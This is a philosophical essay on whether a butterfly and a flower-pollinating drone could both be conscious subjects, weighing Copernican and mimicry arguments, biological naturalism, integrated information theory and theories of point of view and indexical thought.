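Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, the same elements allow about 10^54 possible sets, and a partial search found thousands of alternatives that also do well on certain useful properties. Life might use other elements too. Silicon can form many more stable compounds in sulphuric acid, which is present in the clouds of Venus, than in water. Organisms in such acid might have molecules with a carbon backbone and silicon attached. But astrobiologists whom Pober and Schwitzgebel cite call life with a silicon backbone "almost certainly impossible".

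A sophisticated organism would also need billions of specialised cells, or something equivalent, and a control system that sends signals quickly and adapts to experience. Some exotic forms of life, such as organisms made of droplets without membranes, might be unable to grow a large body. But bacteria, fungi and plants send signals without neurons, and Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why fast, adaptive signalling should require our chemistry. Their position is reasonable, although an actual example would be stronger evidence than the lack of a known obstacle.

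The first two premises are in some tension. If civilisations are rare because only a narrow range of chemistries can produce them, the few that exist will tend to have chemistry like ours. The low bar for a substantial difference eases this tension, since it would be surprising if a thousand species with separate origins all used the same amino acids.

### From behaviour to experience

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) call an entity behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, complex communication and complex cooperation. They define all three by behaviour, without assuming anything about experience. Their example is an alien species that builds devices to extract food, avoids threats well in advance, and coordinates over long distances using complex signals.

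In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel rejects the argument that spacefaring aliens must be conscious because nothing else would explain their behaviour. People are mostly unaware of how they keep their balance when walking, and he assumes that the computers that beat chess experts are not conscious at all. A sceptic could likewise argue that aliens might build spaceships without being conscious.

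He and Pober rely instead on a principle from cosmology. Astronomers assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that Earth does not occupy a specially favoured position in the universe. The Copernican principle of consciousness extends this assumption to minds: "Among behaviorally sophisticated entities, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness." Suppose a third species tests one civilisation after another with a consciousness detector, and every civilisation fails until the visitors reach Earth, where humans pass. The visitors would think that something extraordinary was going on here. Under the principle, we should not assume that we are extraordinary in this way.

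Evidence could overturn this default, which also does not imply that every sophisticated species is conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of such species were, and less so if 20% were. At 20%, at least 200 of the thousand would be conscious.

All 200 could still share our chemistry, so the third premise needs more support. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that if some sophisticated species lack consciousness, we should expect them to have an important functional deficit too. They see no reason to expect one in every species with a different chemistry. They add that assuming our substrate is the special one would be another failure of modesty. A biologicist will not accept this, because she thinks there are positive reasons to treat living tissue as special. If those reasons are good, they would override the default.

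Another worry is that almost anything is special under some description. Any five playing cards are an improbable hand, but only a few hands, such as a royal flush, would make us suspect cheating. Schwitzgebel and Pober think being the only conscious species would be like the royal flush, because consciousness matters so much. They also restrict the comparison to groups whose consciousness is in question. This rules out comparing us with everything that contains carbon, because we already know we are special in that group, which includes lumps of coal.

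Carter's point about civilisations creates a harder problem. Only a conscious being can find itself conscious. If only one sophisticated species in a thousand had experience, its members would be in our position, and they might wrongly conclude that most of the others had experience too. The visitors with the detector are surprised because they chose which species to test without knowing the results, but we did not learn of our own consciousness that way.

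Schwitzgebel and Pober respond that "observer" can be defined by behaviour, so that the comparison includes species without experience. This makes the comparison fair, but only conscious species can still notice how lucky they are. Someone who counts humanity's existence as evidence that civilisations are common can make a similar inference about consciousness, but anyone who sides with Carter has a reason to resist both inferences and would have to rely mainly on the argument about functional deficits.

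### Whether the argument covers chips

Conscious aliens with unfamiliar amino acids would show that consciousness does not require our exact chemistry, but not that it can exist in a computer, and Pober and Schwitzgebel do not claim otherwise. They disagree about what to conclude. Pober thinks we should assume a substrate cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that their joint argument gives no such reason for current chips. He does not say that consciousness requires metabolism or any other particular biological process. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that our own substrate is not required, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon, provided that it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

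Pober's caution seems right for a chip considered only as a material. It is harder to defend if a machine made of chips behaves as impressively as the aliens, because the aliens' behaviour was the reason for giving their unfamiliar chemistry the benefit of the doubt.

Schwitzgebel and Pober agree on one reason to doubt that many machines are conscious, which they explain with butterflies. In the standard example, viceroys evolved to look like monarchs, which are toxic, and predators that have learned to avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. A viceroy's colours are therefore poor evidence that it is toxic, because the predators' reaction is enough to explain them. Similarly, a chatbot's friendly greeting is poor evidence of friendliness, because its developers trained it to produce text like ours for people who would understand it. Such a machine might still be conscious, but its humanlike words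 are not enough to show it.

The pollinating drone is not a mimic in this sense, because engineers designed it to fly to flowers to move pollen, not to get a reaction by resembling an insect. Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar point about robotic probes that aliens might send to explore the galaxy. A drone with painted wings that fluttered around a garden to charm visitors would be a mimic.

### The butterfly and the drone

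Neither the swallowtail nor the drone comes close to human-level sophistication. The swallowtail seeks food and picks out flowers by colour, but it does not make long-term plans with other swallowtails or use a language with grammar. The drone pursues a single goal that its engineers chose. A fleet of drones could share a list of finished flowers, which would be a simple form of communication and cooperation.

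This does not show that either of them lacks experience. Schwitzgebel and Pober treat human-level sophistication as sufficient for assuming consciousness, but not as necessary. They also allow a lower threshold, on which we should by default regard aliens as conscious if they are as sophisticated as the animals we are justified in regarding as conscious on Earth. To illustrate how much this would widen the argument, they suppose that each galaxy has a million planets where life reached roughly the level of vertebrates, octopuses and some insects. There would then be 10^18 such planets, and some of their inhabitants would probably have very strange chemistry.

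But the lower threshold includes the butterfly only if we already think that nearly all animals on Earth at or above its level of sophistication are conscious. The argument therefore cannot establish that a butterfly has experience, and the evidence for that has to come from research on insects. The argument can, however, extend the conclusion from butterflies to equally sophisticated creatures made of other materials.

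The drone is not yet such a creature. It matches the swallowtail at finding and approaching flowers, but a swallowtail also has to feed itself, escape predators, find a mate and choose where to lay eggs. If butterflies are conscious and engineers built a machine that could do a comparable range of tasks, Schwitzgebel's view would give some reason to take the machine seriously as a subject. Pober would still want a reason to think chips can support experience.

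Even if the drone is a subject, its experience might be nothing like the butterfly's. Under Chalmers's principle, systems with matching organisation have matching experiences, but Pober and Schwitzgebel expect different materials to produce differently organised minds. Their argument gives no reason to think that the blue flower looks the same to the drone as to the swallowtail, let alone that one subject has both experiences.

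## The view that living matter or physical structure is needed

A biologicist needs a positive reason, not just a list of differences, to expect experience from a butterfly's nerves but not from a drone's chips. The butterfly has scales and the drone has propellers, for example, but neither fact seems to bear on whether either of them has experiences. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* points out that biologicists do not always make clear which property computers lack, or why that property matters.

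In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) claims that a brain does different things from a computer, whatever program the computer runs, and that some of those things matter for having a mind. He points out that biologicists can hold this view without believing that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and still differ in whether they are conscious. A functionalist can accept that brains and computers do different things but deny that the differences matter. The dispute is then about whether particular activities matter, and biologicists have proposed several.

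### Rhythms in the brain

Godfrey-Smith's candidate is the large-scale electrical activity of nervous systems. In *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) proposes that felt experience is characteristic of nervous systems that combine this activity with network interactions between neurons. In these interactions, a neuron fires and releases chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. Engineers can reproduce this network activity fairly readily in a computer. The large-scale activity consists of slower rhythms across large parts of the brain, which arise when charged particles flow back and forth across the membranes of many cells in a coordinated way. Electrodes on the scalp can record these rhythms as an EEG. The rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms, but he thinks the two are partly distinct.

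The rhythms change when people fall asleep, go under an anaesthetic or concentrate. This is weak evidence that they matter to experience, because many neuroscientists think they are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Things without minds, such as pendulum clocks, can also synchronise. Changing a rhythm and seeing what happens to the person would give more convincing evidence. Godfrey-Smith mentions an experiment in which an electrical device on the scalp made one slow rhythm more synchronised, and people then did better at memory tasks. So at least one rhythm probably affects memory, although this doesn't show that it contributes to experience.

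Some of the most relevant evidence comes from flies, which are much more closely related to butterflies than people are. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, who showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at its own rate. The experimenters could tell which object a fly was attending to because that object's flicker rate appeared in the fly's brain activity. Flies usually prefer larger objects, but after the experimenters activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to associate the small object with reward, the fly was more likely to attend to the small one. The brain's own faster rhythm, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, also synchronized with that object's flicker. In earlier work, this faster rhythm was much weaker when flies were in a sleep-like state.

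The experimenters changed the fly's attention and found that the rhythm changed. They did not change the rhythm directly to see whether attention changed too, and Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that such a test would have been more convincing. The flies were also attending only in the minimal sense of selecting a target, which the drone can do without such a rhythm.

Godfrey-Smith therefore needs another step to get from attention to experience, which he offers as speculation. A person looking at a flower may also hear traffic, feel tired and be in a bad mood, and all of this affects what the moment is like for them. He calls the whole an experiential profile. A brain-wide rhythm that the senses, body and mood all modulate at once has a similar form, so it could help explain why experience is like this. But this similarity does not single out electrical rhythms, because software can also have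 a single overall state that many inputs adjust. For example, a low battery could make a drone slower, more cautious and less choosy about flowers all at once.

Ned Block has raised another difficulty. Modern electric lights flicker at many frequencies, which might be expected to disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered a lot to consciousness, the flicker should have more obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question but did not answer it. Simple rhythms also occur in *Hydra*, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, so either rhythms are not enough for experience or some very simple animals have experience. Godfrey-Smith expects no sharp line between conscious animals and the rest, so a butterfly might be a borderline case.

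A computer could calculate how such a rhythm would behave, but no wave would pass through the computer. Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine could have real rhythms if engineers built different hardware, in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affected the rhythms and each node had something like a cell membrane. Such a machine might not need to be alive. Silicon can host processes that depend on its physical layout. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes how Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits relied on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to overcome by running the process in fridges set at different temperatures. An ordinary drone's processor doesn't work this way, because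 its designers want the same program to give the same result on every chip.

### Electricity and chemistry

The realiser of a role is whatever fills it, such as the wedge that serves as a doorstop. In a 2025 paper, Block argued that functionalists neglect the possibility that consciousness needs the particular biological mechanisms that realise the roles in a brain. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, calls these mechanisms "subcomputational" because they lie beneath the computations they carry out.

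One candidate is the way brain signals alternate between electricity and chemistry. An electrical pulse travels along a neuron, chemicals carry the signal across the gap to the next neuron, and the signal becomes electrical again. Block considered whether the chemical stage matters because it lets neurons inhibit one another, but he conceded that electrical connections can do this too. He also considered learning, which in animals depends on chemical connections.

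Godfrey-Smith thinks the alternation may have a simple engineering explanation. A brain that broadcast chemicals without targeted connections would be slow. A purely electrical one could be very fast, but might be hard for experience to rewire. Using both may be nearly inevitable in all but very simple nervous systems. That would explain why a swallowtail's brain works this way, but not why there should be something it is like to be a swallowtail. Block himself concluded that explaining why biology is crucial, if it is, would take a breakthrough.

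Block therefore raises a serious possibility but does not give a positive explanation. Every being we know to be conscious has both the computations and the electrochemistry, so studying the two together cannot show which matters. Anyone who attributes consciousness to only one of them is going beyond the evidence.

Functionalists reply that a realiser also has a role. A chemical at a synapse, for example, changes how likely the next neuron is to fire. If another mechanism had the same effect, it is hard to see what would be missing, or how an experimenter could find out. Block answers that if we keep going down to smaller mechanisms, we eventually reach something that is not a computation. That may be true, but something can have a function without being a computation, as a gut does when it digests food.

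The reply works well against anyone who thinks that chemicals add feeling beyond their effects. It works less well against Godfrey-Smith, who already accepts that biology matters through what it does, but doubts that a computer does those things. Seth also argues that the brain's roles may be hard to separate from its tissue. Ordinary computers use energy to correct errors constantly, so that a program will run identically on different machines. Brains use so little energy that, if they compute at all, they probably do it in ways that depend on their particular cells. This suggests that a brain's computations are hard to copy, but it doesn't settle whether experience requires them.

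Block also noted that theories about computation tend to favour sophisticated AI over simple animals, while theories about realisers may do the opposite. If electrochemical signalling matters, the swallowtail has it and no software update can give it to the drone. The drone would need a new kind of controller that worked with ions and released chemicals, which Block's proposal does not rule out. But a functionalist need not rank the drone above the butterfly. As noted in the blog post, neuroscientists study computation in ant brains, and the kind of computation may matter more than the amount.

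### Staying alive

Seth looks for the answer in the fact that animals have to keep themselves alive. He begins with predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and uses its errors to improve the predictions. On this theory, what a person consciously sees is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals.

The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control the body's condition. A predicted body temperature can work like the setting on a thermostat. If the body is colder than predicted, the brain can reduce the error by making the person shiver. Seth thinks these two uses of prediction help explain why seeing feels different from having an emotion. Sight presents objects laid out in space, which suits finding out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad, which suits keeping the body in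 a condition to survive. This is a better argument than pointing to a difference in materials, because it connects a biological function to what experience is like.

He then extends the point about survival to single cells. Some neurons appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, so a single pulse can both send a signal and protect the cell. Cells also continually rebuild their own parts, including the membrane that separates them from their surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars rather than its own parts, and a drone does not grow new chips.

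Seth connects cells to perception using the free energy principle. The surprisal of a sensory signal *s*, −log *p*(*s*), measures how unexpected the signal is under a model of the world that gives it probability *p*(*s*). An organism cannot minimise surprisal directly, but it can minimise variational free energy, which is never lower than surprisal. Under certain mathematical assumptions, this amounts to reducing prediction errors. An organism that does so will tend to remain in the states it expects to be in, such as being fed and intact. Seth suggests that metabolism, self-production and perception all minimise free energy in the same physical sense, though he acknowledges that researchers still dispute this.

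Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks this is the wrong way to defend the importance of biology. A male funnel-web spider could avoid most surprises by staying in its den for years, but it has to leave and risk them in order to mate. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was right. Neither animal acts to make its sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith accepts that prediction may be important in perception, so his objection leaves Seth's account of seeing largely intact. It is more damaging to the idea that a single drive to reduce surprise connects everything from a cell's metabolism to a butterfly's flight.

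Seth allows that a robot could have real needs. It might have to maintain its energy supply and its structure, and it could regulate both. The drone that recharges at flowers would be a simple example. But he thinks such a robot would lack autopoiesis.

This creates a problem for Seth's argument. His most persuasive link between life and experience is the one between regulating the body and feeling good or bad, and a robot could regulate its body. He denies that robots can produce themselves, but it is much less clear how rebuilding one's own cells would explain the way anything feels. Seth would answer that regulation and self-production cannot be separated in animals, because the regulation of the whole body is embedded in cells that also maintain themselves. That describes animals well, but it does not show that regulation without self-production would occur without feeling.

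Seth also points out that a simulation usually lacks the physical properties of the thing it simulates. Simulated rain, for example, doesn't make anything wet. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* replies that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. The two sides disagree about whether experience is like rain, which has to be wet, or like chess, which a computer can really play. Seth accepts that a simulation would be enough if consciousness were a matter of computation. Seth's point about simulation has limited force for the recharging drone, since the drone would really run out of power.

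In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that engineers could soon build many, if not all, of the properties that Seth discusses into machines. Some AI systems already use predictive processing, and some experimental chips rely on continuous physical processes and fine timing. Machines may therefore soon have any definite property that biological naturalists name, and if biological naturalists respond by repeatedly moving to another property that machines still lack, they are choosing it only because machines lack it.

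Kleiner suggests that biologicists could avoid this problem by claiming that no single formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. Engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, so no design of theirs would make what they built conscious. This would protect the view, but biologicists could no longer say what the butterfly has that the drone lacks.

Seth is less troubled by the dilemma because he does not think consciousness must be carbon-based. If engineers made a machine that was alive in the relevant sense, he would consider it a candidate for consciousness. He also concedes that the apparently intrinsic properties of living matter may turn out to be functions at a finer level of detail, but he says life would still matter. A functionalist could accept this and add self-production to the list of necessary functions. Seth and the functionalist would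 still disagree about the practical question for this drone, which is whether running the right program on ordinary chips could be enough for consciousness.

Seth holds that only living things are conscious, but he doesn't claim that all of them are. A plant rebuilds its cells and maintains its boundary, as a butterfly does. So even if Seth is right, the butterfly might lack whatever else consciousness requires.

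### A boundary that makes itself

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, treat self-production as what distinguishes a subject. Their view, biological idealism, is that experience is fundamental and that a living, self-producing body is what a subject looks like from the outside. They reject the usual assumption that the world is fundamentally physical and that experience emerges from it. They describe physicalism as the default in this debate, so theirs is a minority position.

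Some proponents of this view compare reality to an ocean. Inanimate objects are passive ripples, and a living organism is a whirlpool that actively keeps itself going. The whirlpool's boundary separates one subject from everything around it. On their view, the butterfly is a subject because it maintains such a boundary. The drone doesn't maintain one, so it is at best a good imitation of a subject, however it behaves.

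Their view depends largely on a distinction between experience in Nagel's sense and experience in a more basic sense, which is undergoing the process of staying alive. They compare Nagel's kind to waves on a pool and the basic kind to the pool itself, which is there even when calm. An organism has the basic kind even in dreamless sleep. In one of their examples, a person under anaesthetic has a toe cut off and feels nothing, but still undergoes the loss in the basic sense.

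The example also shows why the argument does not settle whether the butterfly or the drone is a subject as defined earlier. If an organism can undergo something in the basic sense without feeling it, then a butterfly could live its whole life without there being anything it is like to be it. Bekkers and Ciaunica consider whether a machine might have experience in Nagel's sense without being alive, and reply that such experience would be so unlike ours that we should not call it consciousness. But changing the word would not change whether there was something it was like to be the drone. Making experience fundamental also does not explain why its boundaries should match those of living bodies, since a different idealist could draw them around some machines.

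### What a system does to itself

Integrated information theory, or IIT, also makes consciousness depend on physical facts about a system, but being alive is not one of them. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start from features that they think every possible experience must have. For example, an experience is a single whole, so nobody could have half of one visual experience while someone else had the other half. They then look for the corresponding features in a physical system's power to produce effects and to be affected. This gives them five postulates about any system that supports consciousness:

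1. Intrinsicality. The system must affect itself, and not only things outside it.
2. Information. Its present state must pick out a particular earlier state and a particular later state of the system.
3. Integration. It must do this as a whole, so that dividing the system would lose something.
4. Exclusion. It must have definite limits. Among overlapping sets of parts, only the most integrated set counts.
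5. Composition. Its parts, alone and in combination, must have causes and effects within the system, and these must overlap to form a structure.

If a system meets the first four requirements, there is a subject. Tononi and Boly hold that the structure described in the fifth then fully accounts for what the experience is like. The butterfly and the drone would have the same kind of experience only if they had the same kind of structure, so it would not matter whether they landed on the same flower.

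Two tiny circuits show how this view differs from functionalism. Each must turn a lamp on, off, on and off over four clock ticks.

The feedback circuit has two units, A and B. At every tick, each unit copies the other's previous state. A controls the lamp and starts on, while B starts off. The units keep swapping states, so the lamp alternates between on and off.

The feedforward circuit has four units in a row, P, Q, R and S. At every tick, each unit copies the one before it, and P copies an outside wire that is always off. The units start as off, on, off, on, and S controls the lamp. S starts on, then takes R's starting state, then Q's, then P's, so this lamp goes on, off, on, off, matching the other lamp for all four ticks.

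To test for integration, Tononi and Boly divide a system into parts and cut the influence of one part on another. Suppose we cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss set B's next state. Before the cut, the pair's current state determined its next state with probability 1. After the cut, A still enters the same state it would have entered before, but B does so only half the time, so the probability of the pair's original next state falls to ½. In a simplified version of the theory's calculation, the loss is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 bit, so the pair can't be divided without a loss.

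In the row, the others have no influence on P, so a cut that blocks influence from them to P changes nothing. The probability of the correct next state stays at 1, and the loss is log₂(1 ÷ 1), or zero. IIT measures a system's integration at the cut that loses the least, so the row has no integrated information, and neither does any shorter stretch of it. On IIT, only the loop meets the requirement, although both lamps did the same thing.

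This example is awkward because a loop of two units seems an unlikely subject. Tononi and Boly describe such very small systems as "ontological dust" that would not be conscious in any meaningful way. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, is more willing to accept that they might be minimally conscious. She argues that any complete theory will imply that some simplest system is conscious, and that adding a minimum size to avoid this would be arbitrary. Her argument is fair, though it does not make a conscious two-unit loop any easier to believe in. It also counts against functionalists, since a few artificial neurons can perform simple versions of many of the functions they consider important.

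### The chip and the program

The network that recognises flowers in the drone is mostly like the row, with signals passing from the camera image to a decision about whether it shows a flower. But IIT applies to the physical chip and not to a diagram of the program, so the network's structure alone doesn't show that the drone fails the test. A programmer could add feedback to the software without adding the same loops to the hardware. Albantakis describes a model in which a small standard computer simulated a simple integrated system but had a fundamentally different causal structure. Tononi and Boly conclude that present-day computers could do everything people do without having the experiences that people have.

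Under IIT, a machine could in principle be conscious if its hardware had the right connections. Seth notes that a network with the right physical feedback would have some consciousness on this theory, whatever it was made of. Chalmers's silicon duplicate may therefore be a better candidate for consciousness than a simulated brain. The causal structure might survive if a chip replaced each neuron and kept all its physical connections, but it probably would not if a single processor calculated what all the neurons would have done.

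Functionalists object that nobody could ever test this. The row of units can replace the loop for four ticks, and a longer row could replace it for longer. Suppose somebody could replace the loops in a whole brain with one-way connections and preserve everything the person said and did. IIT implies the person would no longer be conscious, but every experiment would give the same results as before. Adrien Doerig and colleagues put forward this case, known as the unfolding argument, in 2019. They concluded that the loops cannot be necessary to explain the evidence about consciousness.

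Albantakis replies that the argument ignores first-person evidence. A healthy adult knows that she is having an experience when she reports one, and the replacement would have no experience to check its report against. This explains how the two cases could differ, but it does not help us choose between IIT and a theory on which both are conscious, because each of us has only ever had a brain with loops.

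Supporters of IIT can point to some successes with human brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience. IIT accounts for this because the cerebellum has separate modules and its signals run mostly one way. The theory also accounts for the loss of consciousness in deep sleep, when interactions between neurons in the cortex break down. But a functionalist can explain the same facts, because the cerebellum does a different job from the cortex and a sleeping brain does a different job from a waking one. Separating the two theories requires cases in which the function stays the same but the causal structure changes, and the unfolding argument is about those cases.

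Inferring the integration of experience's physical basis from the unity of experience is also a considerable step. Someone can agree that seeing the left and right sides of a room is a single experience and still wonder why the system behind it must lose something however it is divided. A picture can show a whole landscape even though each dot of ink is independent of the others. Tononi and Boly defend the inference by pointing to what the resulting theory explains, so its credibility depends on evidence that so far comes from people. They think too little is known about the nervous systems of most other species to apply the theory reliably, and this is probably true of butterflies too.

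## The view that a subject is a point of view

A photograph shows a garden from where the camera stood, and in that weak sense a camera has a point of view. Some philosophers think that a richer kind of point of view makes something a subject. Having a point of view doesn't obviously require neurons, so on this approach the butterfly and the drone might both be subjects. One might also think that if they had the same point of view, they would be the same subject.

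Whether that follows depends on what a point of view is. Philosophers use the phrase for at least three things. It can mean a representation of the world organised around a centre, like a driver's map with an arrow in the middle. It can mean the way a thinker uses indexicals, which are words or thoughts such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. A few philosophers think reality itself includes facts that hold only from one subject's position.

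### A world with a centre

In *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, Metzinger (2013) looks for the simplest form of self-consciousness, which he calls minimal phenomenal selfhood. In 2009, he and Olaf Blanke had proposed three ingredients: identifying with one's body as a whole, seeming to be at a particular place and time, and having a first-person perspective. The perspective could be purely geometrical, which Metzinger calls weak. When someone looks round a garden, for example, everything appears near or far, left or right, from a point that normally lies inside the body she takes to be hers. In a strong perspective, she would also experience herself as directing her attention or thoughts.

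Dreams and out-of-body experiences led Metzinger to doubt that identifying with a body is necessary. Some people who seem to leave their bodies report being only a point in space. He cites a review in which, across six studies, an average of 31% of people with out-of-body experiences described themselves as "pure consciousness", though he warns that they may not all have meant the same thing. In one bodiless dream, the dreamer was thinking about an examination and saw only an open book, but there was still somebody looking at it from somewhere. Metzinger therefore favours a simpler definition based on Jennifer Windt's work, "transparent self-location in a spatiotemporal frame of reference". "Transparent" here means that the system does not experience its representation as a representation. For example, somebody looking at a flower seems to see the flower itself, not a model of it made by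 her brain.

The drone easily meets the geometrical part of this definition, because its software locates the flower relative to the drone. A butterfly would meet it too if its brain represents the flower's position relative to its own body, which research on insect brains would have to establish. The drone also seems to meet the transparency condition easily, because its software cannot represent its coordinates as a model. But a car's navigation system would then qualify too. Metzinger avoids this result by requiring the self-location to be conscious. His definition therefore describes the simplest self that an experience could contain. It does not identify which systems have experiences, and the drone could meet the geometrical part without having any.

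Metzinger also asks how an experience of "I am this, here and now" differs from one of only "this, here and now". A butterfly might have only the second kind of experience, in which there is blue ahead but nothing that feels like a self. It would still be a subject, even if it lacked minimal phenomenal selfhood.

Two bodies side by side cannot have exactly the same centre, but engineers could get close by fixing a tiny camera to the butterfly's head and sending the pictures to the drone. The drone's software would then represent the flower from almost exactly where the butterfly is. There would still be two representations, one in each body. If a bird ate the butterfly, the drone's software could go on calculating from the last picture. Sharing a centre would make the two representations alike only in where they represent the world from.

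### An agent with an outlook

"Perspective" can also mean an attitude towards things rather than a position among them. An anxious person hears an ambiguous noise as a threat, and the same half-filled glass can look like enough water or too little. In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, Pae (2026) tried to build a simple version of such an attitude into software.

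Pae's agents have a fast internal state, which tracks what they are sensing, and a slow one, *g*, which is supposed to act as their perspective. At each step, the program mixes the old value of *g* with a new signal *h*:

*g*(new) = (1 − *d*) × *g*(old) + *d* × *h*

The smaller *d* is, the more slowly *g* changes. During training, the program also penalised sudden changes in *g*. The agents learned to predict what they would sense next and to favour actions whose results they predicted well. They received no reward for reaching any goal.

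The agents moved around a grid with three zones, which had the same layout but different amounts of random noise in the agents' observations. Pae trained the agent from five random starting points, for 48,000 steps each time. By the end, the agents spent nearly all their time in the quietest zone. Pae then swapped the noise levels of the quietest and noisiest zones back and forth, usually every 40 steps. After each swap, *g* changed gradually, along a path that depended on the direction of the swap. Pae also measured how evenly the agents spread their choices over the five possible actions. This measure fluctuated quickly and looked much the same after either kind of swap.

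This dependence of a system's state on its history is called hysteresis. Pae considers it "a measurable signature of perspective-like subjectivity", but adds that such a structure "does not amount to full subjectivity".

Even the more modest claim seems too strong. Pae built the slowness into *g*. If *d* is 0.1 and the signal jumps from 0 to 1, *g* reaches 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. A running average of the temperature in a greenhouse would lag in the same way, and would also rise after a change in one direction and fall after a change in the other, but nobody would think it had an outlook. The comparison with the agents' choices is also uneven. Pae measured *g* along the line that separates its average values under the two noise settings, which makes a difference between the settings easy to see. For the choices, Pae used a general measure of spread.

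Pae suggests a better experiment, changing *g* directly while holding everything else fixed and observing what the agent does. For example, if a drone had spent hours finding few flowers, a slow state might make it treat every doubtful patch of colour as a leaf. If changing that state made the drone treat more of these patches as flowers, this would show that the state shaped how the drone handled what it sensed, but not that the drone had felt discouraged.

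Two agents would still be distinct if their outlooks matched. If somebody ran one of Pae's trained agents on two computers with the same inputs and the same random numbers, *g* would have the same value in both at every step. Changing the random numbers on one computer would make the two values diverge, which could not happen if there had only ever been one agent.

### "There is a flower ahead of me"

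Suppose both visitors can think, and each thinks, "There is a flower ahead of me." The word "me" makes it hard to decide whether they are having the same thought, even though the wording is the same.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, while the trail kept getting thicker. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His behaviour changed because he came to believe "I am making a mess."

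Perry argued that no other description of him can replace the "I" in that explanation. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains the indexical. Yet the sentence "I am making a mess" doesn't identify what he believed either, because another shopper who said it would have been expressing a different, false belief. Perry's solution was to distinguish the state a believer is in from what he believes, so that two people can be in the same belief state and believe different things.

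David Kaplan's distinction between character and content makes this more precise. The character of an expression is a rule that takes us from the context in which somebody uses it to what it contributes there. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is using it. The content is what the person says or thinks in that context. For the thought at the flower, this gives:

| | Butterfly | Drone |
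|---|---|---|
| Character | True if there is a flower ahead of whoever is thinking it, at the time of thinking it | The same |
| Content at noon | There is a flower ahead of the butterfly at noon | There is a flower ahead of the drone at noon |

If a gust turns the drone round just before noon, the drone's thought is false and the butterfly's is still true. Their thoughts must differ in content, because the same content can't be both true and false at once.

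Appearance does not affect content. In an example from Kaplan's *Demonstratives*, someone points at Paul and says that he lives in Princeton. What the speaker said would still have been true if Paul had worn a different costume, provided he still lived there. Likewise, painting scales on the drone would not turn its thoughts into thoughts about the butterfly.

Character is still useful for explaining behaviour. The butterfly and the drone both fly forward because each is in a state with the character "there is a flower ahead of me". This fits functionalism, since a state with that character could have the same role in both, and Kaplan's rule doesn't depend on what the thinker is made of.

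Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, placed the shared element in what is believed. Philosophers, including Lewis until then, had often treated the object of a belief as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the belief is true. Lewis replaced this with a property, which he treated as a set of possible individuals. On his view, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Someone who believes "There is a flower ahead of me" ascribes to himself the property of having a flower ahead.

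To show why possible worlds are not enough to describe what someone knows, Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of them he is. If one of them found out, he would learn that he himself has a property the other god lacks. He would learn nothing new about which world is actual, because he already knew every fact about it.

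On this account, the butterfly and the drone believe the same thing, because both ascribe to themselves the property of having a flower ahead. They can share no more than this through indexical thought, and they are still two believers. The two gods, likewise, can both believe "I live on a mountain" without becoming one god. If the gust turns the drone round, only the butterfly has a flower ahead, though both ascribe that property to themselves.

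Lewis's theory is less helpful on whether the butterfly or the drone can have such a thought. *Primitive Self-Ascription* points out that Lewis has to treat self-ascription as a basic notion. It cannot just be ascribing a property to someone who happens to be oneself, because Perry was already doing that when he had beliefs about the shopper with the torn sack. If the notion is basic, there is no further account of what a nervous system or a program would need to count as self-ascribing something.

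An ordinary drone may not need a thought about itself to reach a flower. Its software only ever steers one machine, so it can store "two metres, slightly left" without storing "from me". It would need something like an indexical if it belonged to a fleet and received the message "Drone 7 has a faulty rotor." Drone 7 could store that message and fly on, just as Perry went on pushing his cart. For the message to make the right drone land, something in Drone 7 has to connect the name "Drone 7" with the rotors it controls. A swallowtail presumably never thinks of itself by a name or description, so it can't make Perry's mistake.

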